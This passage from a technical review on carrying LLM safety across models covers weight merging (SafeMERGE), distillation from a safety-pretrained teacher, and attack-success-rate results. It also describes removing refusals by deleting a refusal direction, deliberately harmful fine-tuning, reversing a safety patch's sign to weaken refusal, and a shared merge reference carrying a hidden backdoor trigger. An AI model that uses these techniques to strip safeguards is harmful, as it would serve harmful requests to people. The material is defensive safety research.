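so the reordered network behaves identically. A safety update $\Delta W_1$ made for the original network would have to become $P\,\Delta W_1$ in the reordered one. Adding it unchanged would alter the wrong units. Two models trained separately differ by much more than the order of their units. In the audit, the refusal directions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B had a cosine of about −0.05, so they were essentially unrelated.

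Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it usually changes the weights only slightly and leaves the units in the same positions. If a reference model and a task model are fine-tuned from the same chat model, each weight in one therefore corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other.

A task model made from the base model corresponds too, but SafeMERGE would treat it wrongly. Let $u$ be what the model learned from the task and $V$ the difference between chat model and base model. Measured from the chat model, the task update is $u-V$. Merging every matrix gives

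$$\theta_{\text{chat}}+\alpha(u-V)+(1-\alpha)\Delta_s=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha u+(1-\alpha)(V+\Delta_s).$$

At $\alpha=0.8$, the merged model has only a fifth of the training that separates the chat model from the base model. SafeMERGE may not merge these matrices, because $-V$ lies within the safety subspace and the cosine test ignores its sign. Aegis and the Llama code model are probably such cases, and the telecoms models built by continued pre-training certainly began from base models. Before choosing a repair, a developer can check for this problem by measuring the checkpoint's distance from both the base model and the chat model.

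Activations may be translatable between models. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) learns a mapping between the internal spaces of two image generators from harmless prompts that both can process. It uses the mapping to carry a safety direction from one model to the other, then adjusts the direction's length. This method steers a model while it runs, and a full set of weight updates would be harder to translate.

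### Teaching another model through its own answers

*Can Native Safety Travel?* transfers safety between different models without matching their weights. The teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. They rewrote moderately unsafe web pages as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The model keeps its safety well through fine-tuning but is weak at other tasks, so the aim is to pass its safety to a more capable student.

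The student writes answers to prompts from the teacher's safety data. At each position $l$, the teacher supplies its own probabilities $q_l$ for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities $p_l$ toward them while also training on ordinary instructions:

$$L=0.7\sum_l D_{\text{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)+0.3\,L_{\text{instructions}}.$$

The KL term is large when the student gives high probability to words to which the teacher gives low probability. Because the student generated the text, the teacher corrects the student's own mistakes.

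A student from another model family may split text into different tokens than the teacher does. For example, the teacher treats "ammonium" as one token, while a Llama student splits it into two. The researchers group tokens that cover the same text and compare the groups' probabilities.

They then fine-tuned each student on GSM8K for one epoch. The table gives ASR averaged over four lists of harmful requests. "Ordinary safety training" uses the same instruction and safety data without the pretrained teacher.

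| Student | Training | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| | SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 18.19 |
| | SafeLM as teacher | 1.70% | 11.57% | 9.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 16.19 |
| | SafeLM as teacher | 0.44% | 11.86% | 11.42 |

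SmolLM2, which has the same size and architecture as the teacher, averaged 48.2% on four general benchmarks, compared with 27.4% for the teacher after the same safety training. Two control experiments help explain the improvement. ASR after fine-tuning was 15.5% when the SmolLM2 student learned from answers that SafeLM wrote, and 15.8% when it wrote its own answers but learned from a teacher without safety pretraining. The method therefore seems to need both a safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own answers.

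The evidence is weaker for the largest student. On one list, from a competition on detecting hidden behaviour, its ASR after fine-tuning was 10%, compared with 28% for ordinary safety training. Across the other three lists, the averages were 12.5% and 12.9%, so nearly all of the advantage comes from the competition list. The researchers had only one safety-pretrained teacher available, and the language-model tests used only GSM8K for benign fine-tuning. They got a similar result with a vision-language model, where fine-tuning on science questions raised ASR from zero to 8.8% instead of 33.3%.

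Using an existing teacher avoids pretraining a safe model again, but every student still needs a full training run. For each prompt, the student generates two answers of up to 256 tokens, and both models have to process them. The developer also needs prompts from the safety-pretraining data. Unlike a merge, this training happens before the task fine-tuning, so using it to repair a finished task model would require further experiments to adapt the method.

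### Deliberately harmful fine-tuning

The transferred safety doesn't survive an attack that puts enough harmful data into fine-tuning. The researchers replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, then tested the SmolLM2 students on harmful prompts from the same source. With no harmful data, ASR was 21.4% for the student taught by SafeLM and 38.4% for the one with ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, the rates rose to 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the two students were about equally unsafe, while the teacher's ASR was only 23.2% at 20% and 40.8% at 40%.

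Repairing a model after an attack is a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues' one-example training can restore much of the safety of a model trained on harmful answers, but it requires retraining each model individually. A fixed patch was less successful on the four audited checkpoints whose makers deliberately removed or weakened refusals. It changed their average scores by +1.1, −0.8, −2.3 and +2.0 points, which average to zero. These scores also include false refusals and knowledge, so they may hide some improvement in safety.

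The algebra suggests why removed refusals are hard to restore this way. A common method deletes the refusal direction from a matrix, leaving $W-vv^\top W$. If the patch uses the same direction, the repaired matrix is

$$W-vv^\top W+\lambda\,vv^\top W=W-(1-\lambda)\,vv^\top W.$$

At $\lambda=0.2$, 80% of the deleted part is still missing. A stronger patch would restore more of it but could cause more false refusals in models that never lost their refusals.

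A checkpoint's name can be misleading. The maker of the Qwen model "hh_harmful" probably trained it on harmful requests paired with refusals, though the name suggests harmful training. Its refusal rate on harmless requests was nearly 19 points higher than the chat model's, and in published examples it also declines openly harmful requests.

A published safety component can help an attacker. Reversing the patch's sign weakens refusal instead of strengthening it, so the researchers plan to review the risk of misuse before releasing their patches. Subtracting a SafeMERGE reference from a chat model might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

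### A defect shared by every repaired model

No published experiment seems to have tested whether merging a faulty reference into several task models spreads the fault to them. The closest evidence comes from other shared components.

One version of the audit's patch used a single refusal direction for the whole model and applied it at full strength. On the four small Qwen models, average acceptance of harmless requests fell from 26.3% to 4.6%. With an average that low, none of the four can have accepted more than about 18%. Three had accepted between 23% and 37% before the patch, so the shared design made at least those three worse.

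The patch's effect on false refusals also depends on the prompts used to find the direction. The usual patch raised false refusals by 4.8 points in Vikhr and 4.2 in hh_harmful. When ordinary Alpaca instructions replaced the harmless prompts, the patch lowered false refusals by 1.2 points in Vikhr and 4.5 in hh_harmful.

A weakness in HyperSafe's hypernetwork can also affect many checkpoints, because the same hypernetwork generates a separate side network for each one. When the researchers removed the instruction-following datasets from the hypernetwork's training, harmful answers rose from 0.05% to 4.88% on average, with a clear increase on every held-out task.

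A merged reference might spread a fault in the same way, though this is an inference. If its update contains a faulty part $e$, SafeMERGE adds $(1-\alpha)e$ to every matrix it merges, in every task model. This small share might be harmless, but it could also make the fault harder to notice, because the fault might appear only in combination with certain task updates. A reference that missed a type of harm would leave the same gap in every model that depended on it. One downloaded from an untrusted source could contain a hidden trigger that makes models comply with harmful requests.

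Sharing one reference can make task models fail together without necessarily increasing the expected number of faulty models. Suppose a developer has 20 task models, each reference has a 5% chance of a serious defect, and a defect always spreads to every task model that uses the reference. With 20 independently built references, the expected number of faulty models is one, and the chance of at least one is 64%. With one shared reference, the expected number is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 models fail together. References built separately from the same safety data would also share its gaps, so separate training removes only some of this risk.

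A shared reference lets the developer spend more on testing that one component, although each merged model still needs its own test. The developer should keep every original task adapter and a record of which reference went into which model. If a defect appears later, they can merge a corrected reference into the original adapters without repeating any task training.
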